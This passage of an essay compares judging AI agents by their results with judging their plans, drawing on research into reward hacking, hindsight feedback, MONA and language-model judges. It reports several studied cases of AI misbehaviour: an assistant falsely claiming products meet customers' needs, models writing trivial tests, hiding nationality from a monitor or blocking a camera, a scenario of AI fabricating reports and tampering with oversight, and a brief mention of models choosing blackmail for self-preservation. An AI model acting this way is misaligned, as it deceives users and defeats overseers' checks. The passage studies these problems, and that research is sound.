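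In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found this kind of overconfidence when they trained a language model to predict whether disturbing a gene would have a strong effect on cells. The model's stated probabilities were off by an average of 29 percentage points with the division and about 4 without it. The share of predictions on the right side of 50% was almost the same (67% and 68%), so a developer who checked only that figure would have missed the problem. *AlphaBet* (2026) leaves out the division for this reason when training agents to forecast real events.

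### Losses that don't reach the score

The same division can shrink the effect of a disaster that did occur. Suppose that in each group of eight attempts, four take a safe $0.50 and four take the gamble described earlier, which gains $1 with probability 0.99 and loses $200 otherwise. In 96% of groups no gamble loses, so each gamble has an advantage of +1 and each safe choice has an advantage of −1. When one gamble loses, its advantage is about −2.65, and would be about the same if the loss were $2 million. The gambles' average advantage over all groups is about +0.95, so the agent learns to gamble even though gambling loses $1.01 on average. Without the division, their average advantage would be about −0.76, and the agent would learn to take the $0.50.

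A developer can fix that by changing the formula, but no formula helps with a disaster too rare to occur in training or a loss that comes too late to be scored. If the reward depends on whether parts arrive on time, an agent that buys cheap parts that crack after two years will keep scoring well no matter how many deliveries it makes.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

An outcome-based reward also can't distinguish a sound solution from a faulty one with the same answer. Process-based supervision instead bases the training signal on the steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) is the first thorough comparison of the two on a task in ordinary language. It uses GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

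For the outcome-based version, researchers had a model write 96 solutions to each problem and trained it on those that reached the right answer. For the process-based version, they trained the model to imitate solutions written by people. Human raters then checked the steps of solutions that reached the right answer.

| Training method | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
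| Rewarding right answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then rewarding right answers | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Imitation, then training with a reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |

The first two methods got about as many answers right, but the outcome-trained model's right answers contained a wrong step nearly twice as often. In one such answer, the model had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he uses 6 a day. It wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2, and got the right answer, 12.

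The raters often disagreed about which steps were wrong, so the figures in the last column are rough. The third row also suggests that rewarding right answers did little damage to reasoning that was already good. The rise from 11.4% to 12.1% could easily be due to chance. The outcome-trained model had seen only five worked examples, so the reward may have failed to remove its extra errors rather than caused them.

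The reward model in the fourth row is a second model that predicts, after each step, whether the solution will end in the right answer. Uesato and colleagues trained it only on final answers, yet its predictions agreed with human labels of the steps (85%) more often than with the labels it was trained on (77%). They suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for it than working out the answer. So a reward model trained on results can end up checking the steps, but they warn that this may be specific to maths, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. In other tasks, a bad step can improve the measured result, as when an assistant manipulates a user into reporting more satisfaction.

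Later models get far more answers right, but flawed reasoning has persisted. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, found flawed reasoning behind 20–40% of three models' right answers to maths problems. They then trained one model on whether its answers were right. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the flawed share of its right answers stayed at around 30%. Another language model judged the reasoning, so the figures for flawed reasoning depend on its judgement. Ding and colleagues found that many models are over-critical judges, objecting to minor faults such as unsimplified fractions.

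Multiple-choice questions make the problem worse, because a model can pick the right letter without sound reasoning. *ContextRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that was shown two magnets with their south poles facing each other. Its output wrongly stated that they attract, but it still chose the right option. *Gazal-R1* (2025) describes a medical model whose reinforcement learning used only multiple-choice questions, and acknowledges that the model could learn to give right answers without mastering the clinical reasoning.

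Training on enough questions would discourage pure guessing, which succeeds only by luck. A guess among four options is right one time in four, so any method that is right more often will earn a higher average reward, provided the model tries it. Training can't remove a mistake in an explanation that makes no difference to the answer, or a shortcut that works on nearly all the training questions. These errors rarely or never lower the reward, so adding more questions of the same kind won't discourage them. They do damage later, when a doctor relies on the explanation or a new question doesn't fit the shortcut.

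Ding and colleagues address this by scoring a right answer 1 if its reasoning is sound and 0 if its reasoning is flawed, and a wrong answer −1. Early in training, a group of eight attempts might contain one flawed right answer and seven wrong ones. The average score is then −0.875, so the flawed answer is above average and training makes the model more likely to repeat it. Later, a group might contain six sound answers, one flawed and one wrong. The average is then 0.625, so training makes the flawed answer less likely. They report that this method improved the accuracy of the answers and the reasoning. Treating flawed answers as wrong from the start also helped eventually, but the model improved more slowly at first.

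### Errors in the score

Scores can be wrong as well as incomplete, but random errors are fairly harmless. If an automatic checker rejects 20% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones, right answers score 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1. The gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.7, so training takes longer, but training still favours right answers.

Errors that always favour the same behaviour don't average out. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested a checker that accepted wrong numbers if they were close enough to the right one. The researchers then halved the accepted range so that it lay entirely above or entirely below the right answer. The new checker made fewer mistakes at the start of training but led to worse results, apparently because it taught the model to aim too high or too low.

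It can be hard to establish how often a checker is wrong. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) audited 2,821 cases in which training seemed to have rewarded a wrong program. The researchers could confirm that the program was wrong in only 48% (95% interval 36% to 61%). The rest included adequate programs that had failed a faulty test and programs that had run out of time.

Human raters also make systematic errors, including outcome bias, but this bias does less damage in training than one might expect. Suppose raters give the purchasing agent an undeserved bonus whenever the parts arrive on time. Orders from A will earn the bonus 70% of the time and orders from B 50%. The individual ratings are unfair, but over thousands of orders the agent still learns to prefer A.

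The bias does more harm when people's reactions don't scale with the stakes. If raters approve of every success and disapprove of every failure, the gamble with the $200 loss will get approval 99 times in 100, and so will one with a $2 million loss. If they also count lucky escapes as successes, as participants did in the space-mission experiment, the agent will learn to take risky shortcuts.

### Feedback after the consequences

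Raters often have to score a system before they know any result. A customer who rates a shopping assistant at the end of a conversation is predicting how happy she will be with what she buys. Her prediction depends partly on what the assistant told her, so the assistant can get a better rating either by helping her choose well or by making her too optimistic. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback therefore rewards assistants for encouraging favorable predictions, even if nobody intended this.

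They propose showing raters the consequences first. Waiting for real consequences would be slow, and could expose people to real harm, so they simulate them. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, has four steps:

- The assistant talks to a user, who may be a person or another model.
- The user decides what to do, for example which television to buy.
- A world model, here a language model, simulates what happens next, such as the buyer finding out whether the television has the resolution she needs.
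- The rater scores the conversation in the light of this result.

The simulation must not use what the assistant said. If the assistant falsely claims that a television has 8K resolution, the customer's hopes may rise, but the simulated television stays the same. The simulator may still be wrong, but its mistakes don't depend on the assistant's claims, so the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating. The assistant could still learn to recommend products that the simulator overrates.

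Liang and colleagues tested this mainly in a simulated shop. The assistant knew the price and eight features of three products. The customer had one essential requirement and had to ask about it. The customer's true utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the requirement. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, a customer who needed an 8K television and paid $1,860 when the cheapest one cost $1,438 would have a utility of 0.77. A large language model played the customer and the rater and simulated the consequences.

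When the researchers trained a small model on immediate feedback, its average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' true utility fell to −0.71. The model had learned to claim that products met requirements when they didn't. With hindsight feedback, its rating was lower, at 0.41, but true utility was 0.18. True utility was still positive, at 0.12, when the small model simulated the consequences itself.

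The researchers then tested two trained assistants with 200 people, each of whom shopped in one of ten scenarios. Participants questioned the assistant, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
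|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People first gave the assistants almost the same ratings, although one assistant left them worse off than if they had bought nothing. Their second ratings differed clearly between assistants, and these differences, like those in utility and regret, are far too large to be due to chance.

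This is strong evidence for judging after the fact, and it doesn't conflict with the research on outcome bias. The assistant could see the product's features and the customer couldn't, so the features were what Baron and Hershey call actor information. Because luck played almost no part, a customer who discovers that her television lacks 8K resolution learns that the assistant misled her or failed to check. A lower second rating because of a rare factory defect would have been unfair to an honest assistant, though such defects would mostly average out over thousands of customers.

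The main experiments gave raters only "partial hindsight", in which the customer learns about the product she bought but not about the others. In one failure that Liang and colleagues report, a customer needs a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant says that only the $950 model has them and doesn't mention a $770 model that also does. She buys the expensive one and finds it meets her requirement, so she has no reason to complain. Her result doesn't show what the alternative would have given her, so the assistant can hide a worse recommendation. Showing the rater all the products solves this in a simulated shop, but a real customer rarely learns that much about what she didn't buy.

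### Outcomes that only look good

The raters in the simulated shop learned the truth about the television because the assistant had no control over what they saw, but a more capable system might have some. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano worries about systems that search for plans whose outcomes people will judge to be good in hindsight. Such a system would deceive its judges if that were an easier way to get a good judgement than making things go well.

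Christiano imagines an early failure in which an AI system running a factory fabricates its earnings reports, even though its owners will be angry when they find out months later. The natural remedy is to judge systems over a longer period, which eliminates frauds that people discover in that time, but a fraud that nobody ever discovers still scores well. In the story's later stages, machines tamper with the cameras and records that people use to check on them, and a defence system lets invaders take over a city as long as the invaders help make it look safe.

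The purchasing agent could do something similar on a small scale. A company that waits two years before scoring an order will catch parts that crack, but not an agent that has learned to falsify the inspection reports. That agent will look better than an honest one whose parts sometimes fail.

This is a thought experiment, and Christiano considers parts of it unlikely. In particular, he thinks a system trained on such judgements may well end up pursuing a quite different aim. But the argument shows that hindsight helps only if the judge eventually sees what really happened, a limit that better simulation or longer waiting doesn't remove.

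### Approving steps in advance

Google DeepMind researchers Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a method that avoids rewarding a system for the later results of its actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with its immediate reward plus all the rewards that follow. MONA replaces those later rewards with an overseer's approval, which is an estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer gives this approval without seeing what the action led to.

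Suppose the purchasing agent could weaken an inspection on Monday to pass off bad parts on Friday. Ordinary training would give Monday's action credit for Friday's success, so the agent would learn the whole plan. With MONA, Friday's reward doesn't affect how the agent learns from Monday's action. The agent would learn to weaken the inspection only if doing so looked good to the overseer on Monday. She can therefore keep it from learning the plan without recognising the fraud, as long as she sees no reason to approve of the first step.

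Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three experiments, using the same rewards for both.

In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote a program, which the researchers scored by how many of those tests it passed. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the task they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then programs that passed them without solving the task. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on the good tests.

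In the second, a model summarised loan applications and then accepted or rejected them based on its summaries. It was supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it, but the researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, which the monitor didn't detect. With MONA, the model didn't learn to do this, and its decisions were about as good as they could be without that information.

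The third was a simple grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box so it could collect the reward twice. The MONA agent pushed in a single box, as intended.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested making approval depend on results. In the loan task, they replaced the overseer's approval of a summary with the score a fixed copy of the model earned when it used that summary to make a decision. The model still learned one step at a time, but it went back to hiding nationality in its summaries.

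Farquhar and colleagues present this as a warning about hindsight feedback, including the kind Liang and colleagues use. The warning applies directly only when the final score is flawed. In the loan task, the score rewarded decisions that used nationality, and approval based on results passed that flaw back to the summary. In the simulated shop, the final score reflected what the customer wanted, so passing it back helped. The disagreement is therefore largely about how often developers can trust the final score. Farquhar and colleagues expect developers to be able to trust it less often as systems learn to influence how people evaluate them.

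MONA has the opposite weakness. It relies on the overseer's predictions, which Liang and colleagues showed an assistant can learn to manipulate. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA doesn't stop a system from getting approval for a single flattering or misleading answer. MONA removes the reward for learning a longer deception, but it doesn't guarantee that a system will never carry one out.

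MONA also limits performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol, known as "Move 37", that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably have rejected it beforehand. A system trained with MONA would have had great difficulty learning such a move, because it only learns plans whose value its overseer can see.

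The performance lost by using MONA depends partly on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA would find the best policy if the overseer's approval were a perfect estimate of what an ideal player could achieve after each action. If the approval instead reflects what an expert could achieve, the system will do at least as well as the expert, and it can do better because recognizing a good step is easier than thinking of one. But it will usually earn less measured reward than a system trained in the ordinary way.

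In Go that would be a loss, because the rules define winning exactly. In the programming experiment, the reward MONA gave up came from trivial tests, and the programs were better without it. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA where people can still detect and correct bad behaviour, which they thought was true of systems in early 2025. They intend it for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate reliably.

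A company that used MONA could still learn from results. The manager could use last year's deliveries to predict how each supplier will perform, and approve or reject today's order on that basis. The agent might see that falsifying a delivery record would win it more approval next year, but its training would give the falsification no credit for that later approval.

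## Judging the decision without relying on its result

A company that judges its purchasing agent by deliveries has to wait for them, average out the luck and guess what the other supplier would have done. It could instead look at how the agent chooses. *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Helzner, 2026) separates two questions that people often confuse. One is whether a system's choices agree with known outcomes or with an expert's labels. The other is whether the system combines probabilities and preferences as a stated standard requires. A manager can ask the second question before any parts arrive, if she can state the standard.

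### Choices that fit together

Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, turns that question into a number. The standard is subjective expected utility, which means choosing the option with the highest expected utility according to one's own probabilities and values. Few decision-makers always do this, so the method measures how closely they come to it. It assumes that the probability of choosing option r is

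P(r) = exp(α × EUᵣ) / Σⱼ exp(α × EUⱼ),

where EUᵣ is the option's expected utility, the sum runs over all the available options, and α is the decision-maker's sensitivity. At α = 0 every option is equally likely, and as α grows the choice settles on the best one. The worst possible consequence has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. Without a fixed scale, doubling every utility would look the same as doubling α.

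If an on-time delivery is worth 1 and a late one 0, supplier A has an expected utility of 0.7 and B has 0.5. The table shows how often an agent would choose A, and how often it would choose the better supplier if the on-time rates were 0.70 and 0.68.

| α | Rates of 0.7 and 0.5 | Rates of 0.70 and 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 73% | 52% |
| 20 | 98% | 60% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 88% |

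The measure therefore penalizes mistakes between nearly equal options lightly and large mistakes heavily. It does not use how the deliveries turned out. In this example the manager knows the expected utilities, but usually she sees only the choices and has to estimate α together with the agent's probabilities and values.

Helzner tried the method on two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which chose insurance claims to investigate from sets of two, three or four. The possible consequences of a choice were that neither, one or both of two investigators would agree that the claim deserved investigation. There was no list of right answers, and making one would have meant paying experts who might disagree. Each model first wrote an assessment of every claim in a pool of 30, then made about 300 choices at each of five settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's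 output is.

Raising the temperature adds randomness, which should lower α. For GPT-4o, α fell by about 25 per unit of temperature, with a 90% interval from 7 to 52. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the estimated fall was 3, with an interval from a fall of 43 to a rise of 31. The study could reliably detect only changes of about 36 or more per unit, so Claude's result doesn't rule out an effect as large as GPT-4o's. A second task, with gambles on urns, gave the same pattern.

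An agent with a high α chooses consistently but may still choose badly. If the purchasing agent had misread the records and believed that B delivers 90% of orders on time, it would always order from B and have a very high α. So would an agent that wanted the parts to be late. In the insurance study, the fitted model described each of the 30 claims with 32 numbers, enough to fit almost any pattern of beliefs about them. Only the assumptions that Helzner built in beforehand constrained the fit.

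A low α is ambiguous too, because the agent may be strictly following a different rule. The estimate also covers the whole procedure, from the written assessments to the final choice, so it can't show which stage went wrong. Helzner compares α only within one task and draws no conclusion about which model is more rational.

The manager could remove some of this ambiguity by supplying the odds herself. She could give the agent invented delivery records, raise B's rate from 0.5 to 0.8, and see whether it switches. If it doesn't, it is either ignoring the probabilities or pursuing something other than on-time parts. In principle, choices with stated odds can also reveal how much the agent values each consequence. But in Helzner's simulations, stating the odds in 25 of 50 choices narrowed the estimates of those values by less than 1%. Judging the agent by its choices doesn't require knowing their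 results, but it does require many choices. In the simulations, doubling the number of ordinary choices from 25 to 50 reduced the error in α by 27%.

### Probabilities before the result

Consistency doesn't show whether the agent's beliefs are accurate. To test that, the manager can require a probability before each order and compare it with what happens. She needs a proper scoring rule, one under which a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the probability it really believes. One is the Brier score, which the coma study used:

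Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the stated probability, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose the agent gives a 70% chance that A will deliver on time. Its forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the parts arrive on time and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if they are late. If the true chance is 0.7, its average score will be 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. An overconfident agent that says 95% will average 0.2725. The average is an unavoidable 0.21 plus the square of the error in the forecast, here 0.25² = 0.0625, so forecasting the true 70% gives the lowest, and therefore best, average score.

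After a single delivery, though, the overconfident agent has a 70% chance of getting the better score. The manager would need about 105 deliveries to tell these two agents apart with 80% power, and about 2,600 to tell a forecast of 70% from one of 75%. The scores depend on results as much as a success rate does, so luck affects them in the same way. The forecasts still give her a record of the odds from before the result, which makes it harder for her to claim afterwards that anyone could have seen the delay coming.

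The missing counterfactual is still a problem. If the agent always orders from A, nobody can score its forecasts about B, and a false belief about B may be why it never orders from B. An agent can also forecast accurately but choose badly, for example by ordering from the supplier that it correctly predicts will be worse.

The accuracy of an AI agent's forecasts bears on whether to let it decide. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a person must believe about an AI system before delegating to it, when no results exist yet. To be willing to delegate every possible decision to an agent that shares her values, she needs "total trust" in it, which means that whenever she learns the agent expects a quantity to be at least some amount, she must expect the same. If the agent's values might differ from hers, she also needs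 them to be almost perfectly aligned with her own.

Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. Suppose the manager has no better forecast than a 50% chance of rain. She thinks the agent is too timid because it gives a 60% chance of rain when rain is certain and 40% when rain is impossible. She should still let it decide whether to take a simple bet on rain, whatever the price. It will refuse some bets that she would have taken had she known its forecast, but on average it will never do worse than she would by herself.

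### Hiding the result

A reviewer who doesn't know that the parts were late can't mark the agent down for it. If participants in the bypass replication had rated the physician's decision before reading the ending, they would all have read the same story, and the gap in ratings between success and failure would have disappeared. Reminding people to judge the thinking behind a decision works less well, as Baron and Hershey's experiments showed.

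If reviewers will learn the result anyway, they can write down a rating of the decision first. The evidence that this helps is indirect. The students Baron and Hershey tested often repeated the rating they had given the same case with a different result, which probably made the bias look smaller than it was.

Some scientific journals now accept papers based on their methods, before anyone has collected the data. In 2021 Anne Scheel and colleagues compared such papers in psychology with ordinary ones. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 44% of the papers accepted in advance and 96% of the others. Reviewers can't favour positive results they haven't seen, but researchers may also choose this route for their riskier ideas, so the difference may not be due to bias alone.

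AI agents can carry outcome bias forward in their notes. Many now write lessons after each run and read them before the next. If a good choice fails by chance, the lesson may lead later runs to abandon it. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) tested this in 256 simulated tasks with two tools, one more reliable than the other. The researchers decided which tool the earlier run used and whether it succeeded. Adding three sentences about decision quality to the instructions for writing lessons reduced later use of the worse tool to 7.5% after the better tool had failed by chance. The agents seemed less vulnerable to good luck, since lessons written after a lucky success with the worse tool carried almost none of the result's influence into later choices. These were simple tasks with recorded odds, so the added sentences might help less when an agent has to work out the odds itself.

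Hiding the result also hides evidence about the decision. A late delivery may be the manager's only clue that the agent ignored a warning, and a reviewer who doesn't know about the delay won't look for that warning. Reviewers can avoid this problem by rating the decision before they learn the result and again afterward, especially if they must explain any change in their rating by saying what they learned about the decision from the result.

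A company can also reveal the result through the cases it chooses. If it reviews only orders that went wrong, reviewers know how each one turned out. Out of 1,000 orders, it might instead draw 50 at random from the 300 that were late and 50 from the 700 that weren't, so reviewers couldn't infer from an order's selection whether it was late.

### Rules that protect a reasonable process

Courts can't easily hide the result, since the loss is usually the reason for the case. In 1995 Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how knowing the result affects judgements of negligence. They asked participants whether a city should take a precaution against flooding. Some reviewed the evidence as if at a hearing before any flood, and three-quarters of them thought a flood too unlikely to justify the precaution. Others read parallel evidence as jurors after a flood had damaged someone's property, and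 most of them found the city negligent for not taking the precaution. They also rated the flood as more likely. A procedure meant to counter the bias made no significant difference.

This is mainly hindsight bias, because the participants had to estimate the odds themselves. The finding suggests that a jury can hold a decision-maker to a standard most people would have thought excessive beforehand, and that asking jurors to try harder won't prevent this.

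Under the business judgment rule in American company law, courts presume that a company's directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. A shareholder who lost money has to overcome this presumption before a court will examine whether the decision was wise. Rachlinski argued that rules of this kind help courts to cope with hindsight.

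A good result doesn't excuse a careless process. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), directors approved the sale of their company after a meeting of about two hours, without any written study of what the company was worth. The price was well above the market price of the shares, but Delaware's Supreme Court found the directors grossly negligent.

A company could treat its purchasing agent in a similar way. If the agent had checked the delivery records, looked for recent warnings and stayed within its authority, the manager would not count a late delivery against it. This protects sensible risks, but it also rewards the appearance of a reasonable process. A careful file is some evidence that a human director worked carefully, because directors have limited time, but a language model can write one in seconds for a choice it has already made. Honest belief is also harder to establish for an AI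 system than for a director, who can at least testify under oath.

### Plans that the reviewer can't check

All these ways of reviewing a plan assume that the reviewer knows enough to tell a good plan from a bad one, and she may not. In the earlier example, the agent that read its suppliers' messages got 90 orders in 100 delivered on time. A reviewer who had only the delivery records would reject every order it placed with supplier B, and if she could block those orders, the on-time rate would fall to 70 in 100. Hiding the results from her would make this worse, because they would have shown her that the agent had information she lacked.

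She could ask the agent for its reasons, but the reasons it gives may not be the ones that determined its choice. In the replay experiments, rewriting a model's sentences about self-preservation had little effect on how often it chose blackmail. Tests of language models as judges have found similar gaps between explanations and choices. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), judges comparing two answers chose one more often when it was labelled as new, but their explanations often didn't mention the label. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) extends the test to six kinds of irrelevant information, including the supposed author's gender and race. The researchers change one detail, then check whether the verdict changes and whether the explanation mentions that detail.

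A manager could test her purchasing agent in the same way. If swapping the suppliers' names changes what the agent orders, but the agent cites only delivery records when it explains its choice, she knows the explanation is incomplete. However, she can only find the influences she thinks to test.

Well-written reasoning can also make a bad plan look good. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports that the mere presence of fluent reasoning sways weak judge models, which often overrate wrong answers that come with it. Strong judges are more selective, but high-quality reasoning that leads to a wrong answer can still mislead them. The paper adds that a model that can't tell whether an answer is right is unlikely to evaluate the reasoning reliably. Such a judge therefore can't solve the problem by reviewing the plan instead.

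*Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (Atkinson, 2026) found signs of this in advice about students. Several AI systems recommended what a university should do about each of 800 students at four points in a course, such as sending a reminder, having a tutor call, or taking no action. Atkinson compared these recommendations with a fixed rule and also had a language model score the written advice. The least accurate system, GPT-4o with access to a database, agreed with the rule 56% of the time on average. The next least accurate, GPT-4o with text search only, agreed 65% of the time. The language model scored the advice from the less accurate of the two higher, at 0.818 compared with 0.743.

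The judge gave its top score to one of the two most accurate systems, so it didn't rank the worst advice highest overall. Comparing those two systems gives a clearer sign that writing affected the scores. They used the same model to make decisions and differed only in which language model wrote the explanation, yet the judge gave one 0.849 and the other 0.918.

This is weak evidence about language-model judges in general. Atkinson used one kind of judge, and devised both the rule that defines a right answer and the system that scored best under it. The rule uses each student's final result, so reasonable concern about a student who later passed can count as a mistake. Some figures also conflict. At day 56, GPT-4o with a structured summary of each student reportedly recommended action for 73.5% of students, while action was correct under the rule for 29.9%. Those figures imply an error rate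 of at least 43.6%, but the main results list 89.8% accuracy for that day.

### Language models as reviewers

Companies can't pay people to review every plan, so they increasingly use language models as judges. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested 15 of these judges for known biases. Seven were ordinary language models that explain their verdicts, and eight were typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. The judges compared two answers to the same question, one better than the other.

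Tone had the largest effect. On maths and science questions, rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone cut a typical typed model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Tone had a similar effect on the language models released in 2026. Part of the drop might reflect sound judgement, however. Both answers were correct, and the better one was only clearer and more coherent. An emotional rewrite may have made it less clear.

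Typed models often changed their verdicts when the two answers swapped places, despite instructions to ignore the order, while the 2026 language models rarely did. Asking a typed model once in each order and averaging the probabilities removes this bias. The probabilities also give some warning of unreliable verdicts. Irrelevant changes reversed 30% of verdicts given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. However, changes of tone and invented citations attached to the better answer reversed even confident verdicts.

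A judge may also consider only whether the final answer is right, which researchers call "fallacy oversight". To test for this, Lukassen and colleagues took pairs of answers that both reached the right result and deliberately broke the reasoning in the better one. The probability that a typical typed model gave the broken answer fell by 0.83, so the reasoning did affect its judgment. But the model could compare the broken answer with a sound one, which a reviewer of a single plan couldn't do.

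The danger is greater if the company has its judge score only the answer. *MM-OPERA* (2025), a test of how models connect ideas across images and text, describes two models that might both get 4 for their final answers, while a judge that scored their reasoning steps would give one 1.3 and the other 1.8. Those step scores also come from a language model, so they show a difference that answer scoring misses but don't prove which reasoning was better.

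Making a judge reason before it gives a verdict helps to some extent. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), it made judges more consistent under every kind of irrelevant change tested. For example, reasoning first raised their consistency from about 74% to 83% when answers were padded to make them longer.

Records of earlier decisions can also bias a judge. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had language models decide refund and insurance requests under written rules after seeing three similar past cases. In one request, a customer wants a refund for a game they played for three hours, because an update removed its advertised co-op mode. The rules guarantee a refund only for games played for less than two hours and leave other requests to discretion. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the request in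 all six attempts when the past cases were labeled "approve", but in none of six when the same cases were labeled "deny".

Across 65 such requests, changing the labels from "deny" to "approve" raised that model's approval rate by 42 percentage points. For the three models in the main experiments, the increase ranged from about 30 to 55 points. The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. Without labels, the approval rate was 26 points lower after cases that deserved approval than after cases that deserved denial, perhaps because the new request looked weak beside them. This happened even for requests that human annotators would have approved.

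These labels recorded what someone had decided, not how the case turned out. But suppose a company marks its past orders "good" or "bad" according to whether the parts arrived, and shows those marks to a model that reviews new orders. The model might then judge a sensible order bad because a similar one failed through bad luck, even without knowing the new order's result.

Yao and colleagues chose requests that were close calls and past cases that were almost copies of them, which made a large effect more likely. When the past cases were based on a different request, the labels changed approvals by only 9 points. The researchers also tried having a model decide each past case afresh before showing it. The model made some mistakes, and when a quarter of the stored labels were wrong, this check reduced the resulting shift by an estimated 31–50%, short of their 70% goal.

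### Whether plans or results become harder to judge

One argument for relying more on results as AI systems improve is that reviewers may lose the ability to follow the systems' plans. A Go expert couldn't tell in advance that Move 37 was brilliant, even though anyone could see afterwards who had won. A person can likewise recognise a working program or an on-time delivery without understanding how the system achieved it.

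This argument holds only if the results stay visible and the system can't fake them. The score must also include everything that matters, the task must recur often enough to average out luck, and the company must be able to withstand the failures it will learn from. Go meets all these conditions. So does programming with thorough tests, as long as the system can't change the tests. Routine purchasing comes close, but some defects appear late, such as a part that cracks after two years.

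The opposing argument is that results become harder to interpret, because people give more capable systems larger jobs. Helzner points out that even the consequences of routing an insurance claim may take months or years to appear, and may be hard to connect to the original decision. The purchasing manager needed about 90 decisions per agent for her comparison. An agent that places one order per working day makes that many in a few months, but an agent that negotiates one supply contract a year would take about 90 years.

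It is also harder to tell what caused the results of a larger job. If an agent reorganises a company's whole supply chain and profits rise, the cause might be the agent, a fall in the price of steel or a competitor's bankruptcy, and nobody can observe how the company would have done that year without the agent.

People who conclude from this that reviewers should concentrate on plans assume that plans will remain readable, perhaps because reviewers can divide them into steps or check them with other AI systems. They must also assume that the system will follow the plan a reviewer reads. And they assume that companies will give AI systems long tasks whole, when companies could often divide them into shorter tasks with results of their own. Their argument is strongest for decisions that people make once and can't reverse, such as where to build a factory or when to shut down a reactor.

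The two arguments concern different evidence, so both can be right about the same system. Which of them matters more depends on the task.

| Task | Can a reviewer follow the plan? | Can she learn from results? | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine orders from known suppliers | Yes | Yes, within months | Both |
| Moves in Go | Often not | Yes, after many games | Results |
| A ten-year supply contract | Yes, with effort | Too late, and without a comparison | The plan |
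| Reorganising a supply chain, by a system that knows far more than its reviewers | Only in part | Late, and mixed with other causes | Neither is enough |

Greater capability can move tasks towards the last row, because the system's reasons become harder to follow and its assignments become longer. Hindsight simulation doesn't solve this because it needs an accurate simulator, and MONA doesn't because it needs an overseer who can foresee the consequences.

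A company can sometimes change a task to make delegating it easier to justify. It could let the agent reorganise one warehouse first and compare it with similar warehouses, or have the agent propose changes small enough for a reviewer to check and reverse. Either approach would lose some of the benefit of a single ambitious plan. But Herrmann and colleagues found that delegating a limited kind of decision can be reasonable even when the agent's values differ noticeably from the manager's, which is rarely true of delegating every decision at once.
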